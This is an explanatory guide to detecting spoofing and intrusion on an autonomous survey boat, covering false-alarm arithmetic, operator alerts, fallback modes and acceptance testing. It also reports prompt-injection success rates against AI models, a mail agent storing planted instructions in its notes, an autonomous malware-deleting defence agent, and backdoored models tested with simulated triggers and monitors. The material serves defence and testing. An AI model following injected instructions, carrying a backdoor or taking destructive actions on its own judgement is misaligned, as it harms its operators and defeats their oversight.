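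### Resistance figures and official guidance

AI companies publish *system cards*, reports on the tests they ran before releasing a model. Some now include the success rate of prompt injections. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

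Later models resisted injection attacks better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. Claude Opus 5 has since improved on that result. According to The Decoder, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, attackers' true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, with 95% confidence.

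These figures measure resistance to attack, the equivalent of a better antenna on the boat. They don't show whether the operator would learn of a successful attack or the failed attempts before it. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI has acknowledged prompt injection may never be fully solved, so even owners of the most resistant models need a detector.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has issued guidance specifically for agents. Its October 2025 draft recommended continuous monitoring, among other controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Agency opened consultation on addendum to guidelines and companion guide*. The agency released the final version, whose measures are voluntary, on 17 June 2026 (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

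A separate advisory from the agency recommends restoring a compromised agent from a known good baseline, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*. If the mail agent keeps notes between sessions, reinstalling the program would not be enough, because the agent may have copied the planted instruction into its notes. The owner should keep dated copies of the notes and restore one from before the agent read the message.

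## Alerting the operator and acting when no one answers

Attacks are rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose the ten survey boats together work 50,000 hours a year and their detectors raise one false alarm per 1,000 hours, far fewer than the one a day per boat that the contract allows. Attackers strike twice a year, and the detectors catch 90% of attacks. In an average year, the operators then get 50 false alarms and 1.8 real ones:

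share of alarms that are real = 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 50) ≈ 3.5%

About 28 of every 29 alarms are false. If the detectors raised as many false alarms as the contract allows, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real.

People often overlook how rare a condition is when they interpret a test result, a mistake statisticians call the *base-rate fallacy*. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the same arithmetic to a small computer network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 events if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real.

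If the boats' detectors caught every attack, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 3.5% to 3.8%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to 6.7%.

### Requiring two signs

The boat can reduce false alarms by waiting for two independent signs of an attack. For example, it could compare its satellite position with its compass and log, and also use two antennas to check the direction of the satellite signals. If each check raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours and the checks are independent, both will raise a false alarm in the same hour only once in a million hours.

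| The boat raises an alarm when | False alarms a year | Attacks missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either check finds a sign | 100 | 1% | 2% |
| One check, used alone, finds a sign | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
| Both checks find a sign in the same hour | 0.05 | 19% | 97% |

Requiring both signs almost eliminates false alarms but nearly doubles the missed attacks. The 97% also depends heavily on the two checks producing false alarms independently. If one false alarm in twenty has a cause that affects both checks, such as steep waves that roll the boat, the operators get about 2.5 false alarms a year and the share of alarms that are real falls to 39%.

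Waiting for the second sign also takes time, and the boat has only 25 seconds to detect a fast drift. So when the boat is near the bank, it should slow down at the first sign, even if it does not yet sound the loudest alarm.

### How people respond to false alarms

People who hear many false alarms start to respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students alarms while they worked on other tasks. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real. The other 10% answered nearly all or nearly none.

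*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. In one, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was real. When 10% of alarms were real, the students ended up answering about 16% of the alarms. Ignoring unreliable alarms was partly sensible, because it gave them more correct decisions overall and more time for their other task.

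The result changed when 80 other students could check the underlying data, which took about eight seconds per alarm. Even when only 10% of alarms were real, they checked most of them and made the right decision in 98% of cases. But checking slowed their other work, and in the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were real, they completed about a fifth fewer orders than the students who could not check. When Manzey and colleagues lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, most students kept checking, but an additional task affected how they responded.

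These experiments cast some doubt on Axelsson's belief that a low share of real alarms would teach a security officer to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate. The boats' 50 false alarms a year are about one a week, and a quick check might keep the operators attentive. But the students faced several alarms a minute for less than half an hour, and none had a share of real alarms as low as 3.5%. An operator who sees one alarm a week may check it more carefully than the students did, or may have forgotten how to check it.

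### Can an operator recognise a false position?

A drone's camera shows the ground below its true position, even if its satellite receiver reports a false one. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, studied whether operators could use this to detect spoofing. Participants supervised three or six simulated drones while counting road junctions and steering the drones around danger zones. When a warning appeared, they compared the drone's camera view with its position on the map and decided whether someone had hijacked it. About half the warnings were false.

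In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) report that their 36 participants correctly recognised 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. They analysed 641 of the participants' position checks and found errors in 15% of those that relied on road patterns, 19% that relied on landmarks and 20% that relied on terrain. Participants who spent longer on the checks tended to get more of them wrong.

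If the boats' operators did equally well, they would confirm about 1.4 of the 1.8 real alarms a year and wrongly confirm eight of the 50 false ones. About 15% of confirmed alarms would be real, compared with 3.5% of all alarms, but the detectors and operators together would miss 30% of attacks. An operator's judgement is therefore useful as a second sign of an attack, but it should not be the only way to keep the boat off the bank.

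The boat's operators would probably do worse, because the hijacked drones turned at least 30 degrees off course over land full of roads, whereas a 60-metre error at sea may not be visible on camera, especially at night. The operator could instead compare the radar picture with charted beacons, or the measured depth with the chart.

The timing of the check matters. Elfar and colleagues wrote software that planned a drone's route and scheduled checks where the true and reported positions would be easy to tell apart. In their example, the longer the drone flew without a check, the less likely the next one was to be correct. The drone needed at least five checks to guarantee any chance of reaching the target against the worst possible attack. The survey boat could likewise ask for a check as it passes a buoy, before it approaches the bank.

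### What an alert should contain

An alert that reads "GPS anomaly" leaves the operator to find out everything else while the boat moves towards the bank. A useful alert has five parts, shown here for a false drift of 1 m/s:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The source that the boat no longer trusts | Satellite position |
| Since when | Last confirmed at 14:02:05 |
| The evidence | 16 m west of the position from compass and log, growing by 1 m every second; depth agrees with compass and log |
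| What the boat is doing now | Slowing down and steering by compass |
| When it needs a decision | At 14:02:42 the boat will turn west, away from the bank, unless you choose otherwise |

The start time also matters after the emergency, because the boat may have recorded the wrong positions for depths it measured after that time. The operator can use the evidence to decide which instruments to check. The map should show both positions, not just the satellite one.

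The alert must also stay unchanged long enough for someone to read it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, analysed an imaginary air traffic system whose advice kept changing or took too long to understand. They expect controllers to ignore such advice or follow it without understanding it. One remedy is *hysteresis*, the use of different limits for raising and clearing an alert. If the boat raises an alert at 11 metres and clears it only below 6, a deviation that wavers around 11 metres won't make the message flash on and off.

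### Grading the alerts

Not every deviation justifies interrupting an operator who is watching nine other boats. The boat could use three grades:

- *Notice:* a brief deviation with no hazard nearby. The boat logs it for the next daily review.
- *Caution:* one lasting sign of an attack, with at least ten minutes before the boat could reach a hazard. The operator hears a quiet tone and answers within that time.
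- *Alarm:* two signs, or one sign near a hazard. The operator hears a loud tone and sees a countdown.

The alert's grade should depend on the time left to act as well as the strength of the evidence. A 15-metre mismatch may warrant a caution in open water but an alarm beside the bank.

Each grade of alert needs its own sound. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) discusses air traffic control systems in which one type of alarm is often false and sounds the same as the others, so controllers might start ignoring them all. But a more urgent sound cannot make up for unreliable alarms. In Bliss's experiment, an alarm's stated urgency changed responses only modestly.

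An attacker who spoofs the whole area may trigger ten alarms at once. The display should combine them into one message, "Satellite positions unreliable on all boats", and list the boats in order of how much time each has left.

### A second channel

If an intruder controls the operator's station, the alert may never appear on the screen. The boat's separate monitor should therefore also send the alert by another route, such as a satellite messaging service that delivers it to a duty manager's phone. This route needs its own transmitter, power supply and signing key, so that the intruder cannot block both routes at once. Closing the alert at the control station must not cancel the message to the manager.

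A second channel that takes a minute to deliver a message is too slow to help against a fast drift, but it can still alert the manager to a stolen control station or an altered autopilot. The manager should practise answering these messages, because a phone that receives only one a year may be switched off when a real alert arrives.

### Fallback modes

If nobody answers, the boat has to enter a *fallback mode*, the restricted behaviour it adopts when it can no longer trust its inputs or controls. Each of the usual choices is dangerous in some situations:

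| Fallback mode | Where it works | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the motor | Open water with little current | Beside the bank, where a current of 0.5 m/s carries the boat 60 m in two minutes |
| Hold position | After losing the radio link, if the position is correct | During spoofing, because the boat follows the false drift |
| Return home | After losing the radio link, if the position is correct | During spoofing, because a position that is 100 m wrong can put the route home across the bank |
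| Continue without the distrusted source | Short distances with a good compass and log | Long distances, because an unknown current of 0.1 m/s causes a 60 m error in ten minutes |

Holding position sounds cautious, but it makes the boat obey the spoofer, as the hovering drone that Shepard and colleagues forced down did.

Many drones switch to a fallback mode when they lose satellite navigation. According to DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight*, DJI drones typically stop holding their position and start to drift, while those running ArduPilot or PX4 software usually land or return home. DroneXL says returning home is often the wrong choice. These modes also depend on the drone detecting that it has lost its position. A spoofed receiver still reports a position, so a separate detector has to trigger the fallback.

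The best fallback for the survey boat relies on as few instruments as possible. Before each voyage, the owner can store an escape heading for every survey line, such as "west for two minutes at 1 m/s". The boat can follow it with only its compass and motor, while using radar to avoid other vessels. If the compass is also suspect, the boat can use its echo sounder to check whether the water is getting deeper.

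The choice also depends on what is suspect. After a suspicious command, the boat can continue its last confirmed plan, but if someone has altered the autopilot, the separate monitor must take over steering. The choice is easier for the office's mail agent, which can stop sending messages and wait with little harm.

### Restoring trust

After a few minutes, the satellite position may agree with the other instruments again. If the boat trusts it at once, an attacker can switch the spoofing on and off to control when the boat leaves its fallback mode. Writing about autonomous weapons for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli proposes a rule: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A failed check should remove a permission immediately, but regaining it should require lasting evidence, independent confirmation, a new decision by the operator, or some combination of these.

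The asymmetry makes sense because restoring trust too early can put the boat aground, while withdrawing it too early may waste half an hour of surveying.

Waiting for steady readings isn't enough, however. Suppose the boat trusts its receiver again after one minute without a new deviation. A spoofer shifts the reported position at 1 m/s until the boat raises an alarm about 15 seconds later, then holds the 15-metre error constant. After a minute of steady readings, the boat accepts the false position and steers back to what it takes to be its survey line. Four such steps would move it 60 metres, onto the bank.

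A longer wait may not help either, because after ten minutes the error in the position from compass and log could easily be large enough to hide a 15-metre shift. The boat needs a position whose error does not grow with time, such as one from radar distances to two charted beacons. A sensible rule would be to restore trust after ten minutes of agreement with the radar, and to require the operator's approval before the boat goes back to the bank.

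Oktenli adds that a restored permission should last only as long as the evidence that justified it. If the operator approves a return to the survey line at 14:20 and the radar loses a beacon at 14:21, the approval should lapse. Other attacks require different evidence. A stolen key must be replaced, and an altered autopilot needs a clean installation and a fresh attestation, however well the boat has steered since.

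### Letting the boat fight an intruder

A NATO research group has proposed going much further than turning away from a bank, with software agents that find and destroy malware on a military vehicle without waiting for a person. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) argue that an enemy will jam radio links, so experts elsewhere cannot help. They add that any crew on board will probably lack the skill or time to do the work.

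Kott and colleagues designed an agent that would secretly monitor a vehicle's computers, plan its own response, and delete or quarantine hostile software. It could take destructive actions only on the computer where it runs, under rules set in advance. A remote controller could observe and overrule it whenever a link was available. Kott and colleagues knew of no agent with these abilities when they wrote their report.

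They acknowledge that the agent might disable important software or destroy data on the vehicle it is defending, and argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. This argument is much weaker for a survey boat. Only 3.5% of alarms are real, so an agent that deleted software after every alarm would damage a healthy boat in 28 of every 29 cases, perhaps while the boat was beside the bank.

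An automatic response should therefore be easy to reverse unless the evidence is very strong. The boat can slow down, turn away, refuse a command or isolate a program, and a person can undo each of these later. Deleting the program should wait until the boat is in harbour, which also preserves the evidence.

### Responding in proportion to the risk

A system can also adjust its response gradually instead of switching between normal operation and a fallback mode. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this on simulated cars. Their system, RAIL, measures three warning signs on a scale from 0 to 1: a mismatch between planned and actual steering, the risk of an imminent collision, and unusual readings from the laser scanner. It combines them into one score:

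score = 1 − (1 − 0.3 × steering) × (1 − 0.4 × collision) × (1 − 0.3 × scanner)

When the score exceeds 0.3, RAIL chooses a safer action, such as limiting the speed, and blends it with the action that the driving software proposed:

action = (1 − α) × proposed action + α × safer action

The weight α rises with the risk, and a person can take over at any time. With these numbers, neither a steering mismatch nor the scanner can trigger a response without some support from another sign, because each gives a maximum score of exactly 0.3.

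Wasif and colleagues tested two attacks that lasted five seconds and recurred every 30 seconds. One altered the steering or acceleration commands, and the other made the scanner report an obstacle four metres ahead that did not exist. The table compares RAIL with HAIM, an earlier system that also learned from human corrections:

| Result under attack | RAIL | HAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Altered commands: reached the goal | 68% | 62% |
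| Altered commands: person took over | 37% | 74% |
| Altered commands: crashed or left the road | 34% | 65% |
| False obstacle: reached the goal | 80% | 77% |
| False obstacle: person took over | 3% | 17% |
| False obstacle: crashed or left the road | 11% | 20% |

RAIL halved the takeovers under altered commands, which would matter to an operator with ten vehicles. But a third of these runs still ended in a crash or off the road. HAIM's figures for altered commands are also hard to interpret, because the two rates, 62% and 65%, add up to more than 100% and so cannot describe the same set of runs.

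Wasif and colleagues do not report how often RAIL intervened when there was no attack. They leave operators' workload, and how well operators understand the interventions, for further study. The experiment supports using graded responses to limit damage, but it provides little evidence about how they would affect a real operator.

### Provoking the fallback on purpose

Any automatic response gives an attacker something to trigger. For example, some companies that sell defences against drones jam a drone's radio link so that its fail-safe mode makes it land. An attacker who knows that the survey boat turns west after an alarm, towards the shipping channel, can cause that turn at any moment with a crude false signal that the detector is sure to notice.

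The attacker may only want to stop the survey. If each alarm interrupts work for half an hour, eight crude attacks a day stop it for four hours. Repeated alarms may also wear down the operator before a more serious attack. Axelsson mentions long-standing advice that an intruder facing a burglar alarm should strike during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

Oktenli considers a similar objection, that an enemy could keep a weapon from acting by jamming it continuously. He answers that a system should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. A weapon might lose permission to attack but still be allowed to navigate, observe and pass on information. Similarly, the boat could stop working within 200 metres of the bank but continue surveying in open water, marking the positions of the depths it records there as uncertain.

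The owner should also choose an escape route that is safe whenever the boat has to use it. If the channel is too busy, the survey line needs to be far enough from the bank for the boat to turn without entering the channel. After three alarms in an hour, the boat should go to a waiting area by compass and radar and stay there until a person has investigated. It should never raise its own alarm threshold to stop the alarms, because this would make it easier for an attacker to mislead the boat undetected. An attacker can still halt the survey by setting off repeated alarms, as continuous jamming would, but has much less influence over where the boat goes.

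## Testing the detector before accepting it

When the builder delivers the survey boat, the owner has to check whether its detector meets the contract. Starting with the cheapest tests makes sense, because a detector that raises a false alarm every hour on recorded data is not worth taking to sea.

### Five tests, from recordings to a red team

*Replaying normal operation* measures false alarms but cannot show whether the detector would catch an attack. The tester feeds the detector recordings of ordinary voyages that its builder has never seen and counts the alarms. A computer can replay a month of recordings in a few hours. Urbina and colleagues rate real operating data as the best source for false alarm rates and simulation as the worst. The recordings must contain everything the detector reads, including the receiver's signal strengths and clock errors.

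*Simulated attacks* let the tester try thousands of variations, including some that would wreck a real boat. Urbina and colleagues simulated attacks on the pumps of a water plant because switching real pumps on and off so quickly would have damaged them. The simulated boat has to steer in response to the attack, as a real autopilot would, so adding a false drift to an old recording is not enough. The simulated waves and currents are only as realistic as the programmer made them, and if the simulator uses the same equations as the detector, the residuals will be far too small.

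*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) describes a detector for hostile robots that was trained entirely in simulation. The detector was slightly less sensitive on real robots than in simulation, and the difference was larger when the researchers allowed few false alarms. The survey boat also has to operate with few false alarms.

*Hardware on a bench* means the boat's own receiver, computers and cables. The tester feeds counterfeit satellite signals into the receiver through a cable, so nothing is broadcast, and checks whether the receiver accepts them, whether the computer keeps up, and whether the alert reaches both the operator's screen and the duty manager's phone. The tester can also install an altered autopilot and try to start the motors. But a computer model still simulates the boat's motion, so Urbina and colleagues consider such a bench similar to a pure simulation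 for physical behaviour.

*Field trials* add real waves, real radio noise and a real hull. Broadcasting false satellite signals without permission is illegal in most countries, so the owner needs a licence or a place at an organised event such as Jammertest in Norway. The tester can draw an imaginary shallow bank on the chart where the water is deep, so that the vessel isn't damaged if the detector misses an attack. A trial allows only a few runs, all in the weather of a few days.

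Researchers seldom take testing this far. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists the difficulty of validating spoofing detectors in real flight and the shortage of representative data among the main obstacles to using machine learning to detect spoofing. In 2016, Urbina and colleagues found no earlier work that combined simulation, a physical test plant and real operating data.

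A *red team* is a group that the owner pays to attack the boat. The team should receive the detector's design, equations and thresholds. If it gets the boat onto the imaginary bank, that proves a weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that this team did not find a way in the time it had.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure

Suppose the boat is attacked once in 1,000 hours, for four minutes. A detector that checks once a second and never raises an alarm is right on 99.993% of readings.

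Other popular scores can mislead too. The *F1 score* combines precision and recall. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of attacks flagged and the share of normal data passed, so guessing gives 50%. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) reports a car-network detector with an F1 score of 79.6% and a balanced accuracy of exactly 50% on the same data. A detector that called everything an attack would get those scores if two-thirds of the data contained attacks.

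High balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on which cases the test includes. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) describes a radio detector that decides whether a controller is linked to a flying drone. The detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992 when distinguishing a link from background noise. But when a controller was switched on with no drone, the detector wrongly reported a link in 30 of 60 scans.

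Three measures serve the boat's owner better:

- *False alarms per operating hour.* A percentage of readings means little without knowing how often the detector decides, so Urbina and colleagues prefer the time between false alarms.
- *Detection delay, with misses included.* An average taken only over detected attacks looks better when the detector misses the hard ones. The owner should ask what share of all attacks the detector caught within the time budget.
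- *The harm an informed attacker can do before the alarm.* For the boat, this is the number of metres it moves off its line.

*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) links these measures. It adds up the expected damage from each moment an attack goes undetected and weighs the total against the losses from false alarms. The boat's damage is close to zero until the keel touches the bank and then very large, so an alarm five seconds too late may be no more useful than no alarm at all.

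Few researchers report such figures. *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers on detectors for industrial plants. Scores that treat every reading separately, such as accuracy, made up 89.8% of the measures. Only 48 papers reported detection delay, and 157 gave no numerical measure.

### How many hours and how many attacks

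If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

P(no alarm) = exp(−λT)

For 95% confidence, a detector whose false-alarm rate is at or above the limit must have at most a 5% chance of passing. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, λT must be at least 3, where λ is the limit and T is the test time. To claim fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the boat must run for about 3,000 hours without a false alarm. The contract's limit of one a day requires only 72 hours.

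For detection, if the true detection rate is p, the chance of catching all of n independent attacks is pⁿ. With p at 0.95, this falls below 5% at 59 trials (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048). So 59 attacks without a miss support a claim of at least 95%. If something does go wrong during the test, the numbers rise:

| False alarms or misses seen | Hours to claim fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours | Trials to claim at least 95% detection |
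|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 59 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 93 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 124 |

Catching 95 of 100 attacks supports only a claim that the detector catches about 90% of attacks, because a slightly worse detector could have got the same result by luck. The owner and builder have to choose a row before the test begins, because an owner who adds trials after each miss until the figures look right will accept poor detectors more than 5% of the time.

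Even a good detector can fail these tests. A detector that truly averages one false alarm per 10,000 hours, ten times better than the limit, still has a 26% chance of raising at least one in 3,000 hours and failing. The builder may prefer a longer test that allows two or three false alarms.

Ten boats that together work 50,000 hours a year can record 3,000 hours in about 22 days. But those days all fall in one season, and one storm can cause alarms on every boat. Spreading the recordings over a year would be better. Replaying the same 300 hours ten times does not count as 3,000 hours, because it repeats the same waves.

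The same care applies to counting attacks. The roughly 500,000 messages that Tufekci and Tunc logged came from only five flight scenarios, four of them with attacks. If a tester flies one kind of attack ten times and the detector catches all ten, that supports claiming a detection rate of only at least 74% for that kind, however many messages the flights produce. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures detection delay on a drive with 636 readings, but spoofing began only twice, and detecting both attacks would support a claim of only at least 22%.

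### What 59 successes leave out

The 59-trial calculation treats attacks as random draws from a fixed collection. Suppose the tester picks drift speeds at random between 0.25 and 1 m/s, and a quirk in the filter makes the detector miss every attack between 0.60 and 0.63 m/s. That band is 4% of the range, so the detector has about a 9% chance of passing all 59 trials. The claim that it detects over 95% of attacks in the range would be true, but an attacker who finds the band can avoid detection every time.

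The trials also do not support any claim about attacks outside the range tested, such as a drift of 0.1 m/s or false satellite signals combined with a stolen key. More trials of the same kind would not help, so the tester has to add new kinds of attack. Each kind needs its own 59 trials if the owner wants the same assurance about it.

The false alarm claim is similarly limited to conditions like those in the recordings. This limit is less worrying because changes in the weather are not deliberate attempts to exploit gaps in the test.

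### Published detectors on other data

Koltai and colleagues tested how well detectors work on data other than what their inventors used. They ran five published methods for detecting intruders in car networks on seven public datasets. A method that checks the order of messages reached a balanced accuracy of 99.8% on the Volvo recordings its inventors had used, but only 50%, the same as guessing, on recordings from a Kia.

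One dataset contained identical attacks on two cars. A method that looks for unusual combinations of messages had an F1 score of 89% on the Renault Clio and 30% on the Opel Astra. The kind of attack mattered as much as the car. Another method scored 94% against flooding and 3% against replayed messages.

Koltai and colleagues deliberately did not tune each method to each car, so some of the losses might disappear with careful tuning. Trying other settings for one of the neural networks improved the results only slightly. They also chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 scores on the test data, which makes a detector look better than it would in use, because an owner has to set the threshold before any attack.

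Fault detectors show a similar drop. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) compared four ways of detecting damaged propellers. An autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.991 on a drone with chipped, bent and cut propellers. On another drone with slight damage, the same kind of detector raised false alarms on 42% of healthy data when set to catch 80% of faults. The best of the four methods raised false alarms on 20% of healthy data at the same detection rate.

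Re-running a published detector is often difficult. Pollicino, Stabili and Marchetti (2023), in *Performance comparison of timing-based anomaly detectors for Controller Area Network*, rewrote eight detectors that look for changes in message timing. They found that most inventors had released neither their code nor their data, and several had not explained how they tuned their methods. One of the eight was published without any test. Koltai and colleagues dropped another method from their study because the counts of detected attacks and correctly passed messages seemed to be swapped in its published table. Its inventors confirmed the mistake, but by then the work had been widely cited.

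### Flaws in the public datasets

Some datasets make detection too easy. In the Car-Hacking dataset, which Koltai and colleagues believe is the most widely used, the attacks took place while the car was parked but the normal recordings came from driving, so a detector could score well by recognising a parked car. In the older OTIDS dataset, the documented attack times do not match the data, and the "impersonation" attack never fully silences the real device.

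*A Comprehensive Guide to CAN IDS Data* (2020) concludes that attacks in public datasets are usually too easy to detect and that their physical effects on the car usually haven't been verified. Its own dataset, ROAD, has more realistic attacks but covers only about 3.5 hours of one vehicle on a rolling road. Even if all 3.5 hours were normal driving and a detector raised no false alarms, its owner could claim only that it raises fewer than about 20 false alarms a day.

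Cutting up recordings can also inflate test scores. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) examines systems that identify drones by their radio signals. Researchers often slice a few long recordings into many short pieces and split these between the training and test sets, so a system can succeed by recognising the recording instead of the drone. According to the study, a product advertised at 99% accuracy on such a test may do little better than chance in a new place. Keeping all of a recording in the same set prevents this. For the boat, this means testing on whole voyages that the builder did not use.

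Lamberts and colleagues found that 509 of the 609 papers they examined used only one dataset each. SWaT, a popular dataset from a water treatment plant, contains 36 attacks, and each kind was tried only once.

### Attackers who know the detector

Urbina and colleagues showed why ordinary attack trials are insufficient. In their test plant, a controller adds acid to keep the water's pH near 7. They falsified the pH reading, took over the acid pump and launched several random attacks. A cumulative-sum detector caught them all, so it would seem perfect if judged by these trials alone.

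Then they measured how much damage a stealthy attacker could do knowing the model, the test and the threshold. With the original type of model, the attacker could push the pH below 5, where the acid harms the plant's filters, in less than three minutes. With the best of their more detailed models, this took more than five minutes.

In another part of the plant, they set the threshold so that an informed attacker could not make a tank overflow during attacks averaging 40 minutes. At that threshold, the detector raised one false alarm every 170 minutes. They estimated that interval from eight hours of normal operation, which included only about three false alarms, so the true interval could be as short as an hour.

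*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* reports that four detectors distinguished conventional spoofing from normal flight almost perfectly in simulation, so a buyer could not have used those easy attacks to choose between them. The simulated drone also collided on about 2% of flights without any attack. A red team should therefore also run the boat without an attack, and count only the harm beyond what occurs in those runs.

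*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a US National Academies report on testing AI for the Air Force, reaches similar conclusions about machine-learning systems. It finds that benchmark datasets are inadequate for simulating attacks in operation, and that defences prepared for known attacks do not work against new ones. It also finds that little is known about how such attacks affect people working with AI, which is a reason to include the boat's operators in the trials.

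The owner can hire one red team that has the detector's full design and another that doesn't, then compare their results to see how much the boat's safety depends on secrecy. Much research assumes an attacker with free access to the AI model, and the National Academies consider such attacks unlikely to be practical against a system with ordinary security. This seems to count against giving a red team the full design. But an attacker may not need that access. Dash and colleagues' software learned a vehicle's model and threshold by observing a few missions, without the owner's help. The National Academies also acknowledge that an attack developed on a model the attacker can get hold of may work on the real target.

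The chapter's most useful advice is about *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later sets off with a trigger. Because nobody can test every possible trigger, the National Academies recommend using a simulated backdoor to make the model fail, then checking that a separate monitor notices. For the survey boat, the tester could install an autopilot that steers normally until a secret time and then turns towards the imaginary bank. The tester would have to approve the autopilot's fingerprint first, since otherwise the boat would not start and the monitor would not be tested.

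### An acceptance record for the boat

The owner should record the result for each requirement separately, because a good average can hide a dangerous failure. The results below are invented and follow the six-part requirement, with added lines for the altered autopilot and the informed attacker.

| Requirement | Test | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a false drift within the time budget in at least 95% of attacks | 59 bench trials at speeds kept from the builder; 12 at sea | Pass: no misses | The sea trials alone support only 78%; waves stayed below 1 m |
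| At most one false position alarm a day | Replay of 30 days of voyages | Pass: 19 alarms, so at most 0.93 a day with 95% confidence | All recordings date from summer |
| Refuse every command that fails the sender check | 2,995 forged commands on the bench | Pass: all refused, which supports 99.9% | No test can prove "every"; a stolen key would pass the check |
| At most one false command alarm a month | Replay of 90 days of radio traffic | Pass: none | Radio noise may be worse in another harbour |
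| Show the agreed information in each alert | 59 alerts to ten operators and the duty manager | Pass: all complete | The operators knew that a test was under way |
| Turn clear of the bank if nobody answers | 20 sea trials with an imaginary bank | **Fail:** 18 cleared it | Both failures occurred in a strong current |
| Report an altered autopilot before the motors start | 59 altered programs | Pass: all reported | The manufacturer might sign a tampered update |
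| An undetected attack moves the boat at most 60 m in six minutes | Two weeks with a red team that has the full design | Pass: the best attack moved it 48 m | Calculation allows 54 m; the team did not combine attacks |

Despite the failed line, the owner could accept the boat for survey lines at least 100 metres from any bank, and pay the rest of the price when the builder has fixed the turn and repeated the trials. The boat should also stay farther from the bank when waves exceed 1 metre, until someone has tested it in those conditions.

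The test record should list the fingerprints of the software, settings and baseline that the tester used. Without them, nobody can tell later whether the boat at sea is running the same versions that passed.

### When to test again

A *software update* calls for repeating the replay and bench tests, which a computer can run overnight, and for a few sea trials if the update affects steering or detection. The same applies to updates to the sensors' own software, which the National Academies warn can change the data enough to affect a learned model, even though the sensor looks the same from outside.

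A new sensor needs a new baseline and new tests. The owner also has to recheck what the sensor shares with the others, such as a power supply or a clock.

A *new operating area* changes the currents, the radio noise and the distance to danger. The old detection results may still hold, but a boat that passed with a 25-second budget may not meet a 15-second one. The owner should recalculate the budget, record normal voyages in the new area and repeat the sea trials there.

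There is also reason to retest the detector if its threshold changes, the number of boats per operator rises, or someone publishes an attack that the red team did not try. The same applies if the false alarm rate in actual use is well above the recorded rate, which suggests that the test recordings were unlike the boat's actual work.

Each new test needs some new recordings and new attack speeds. Once the builder has adjusted the detector to the voyages that caused false alarms, replaying those voyages without a false alarm is no longer evidence of how the detector will perform on the next voyage.
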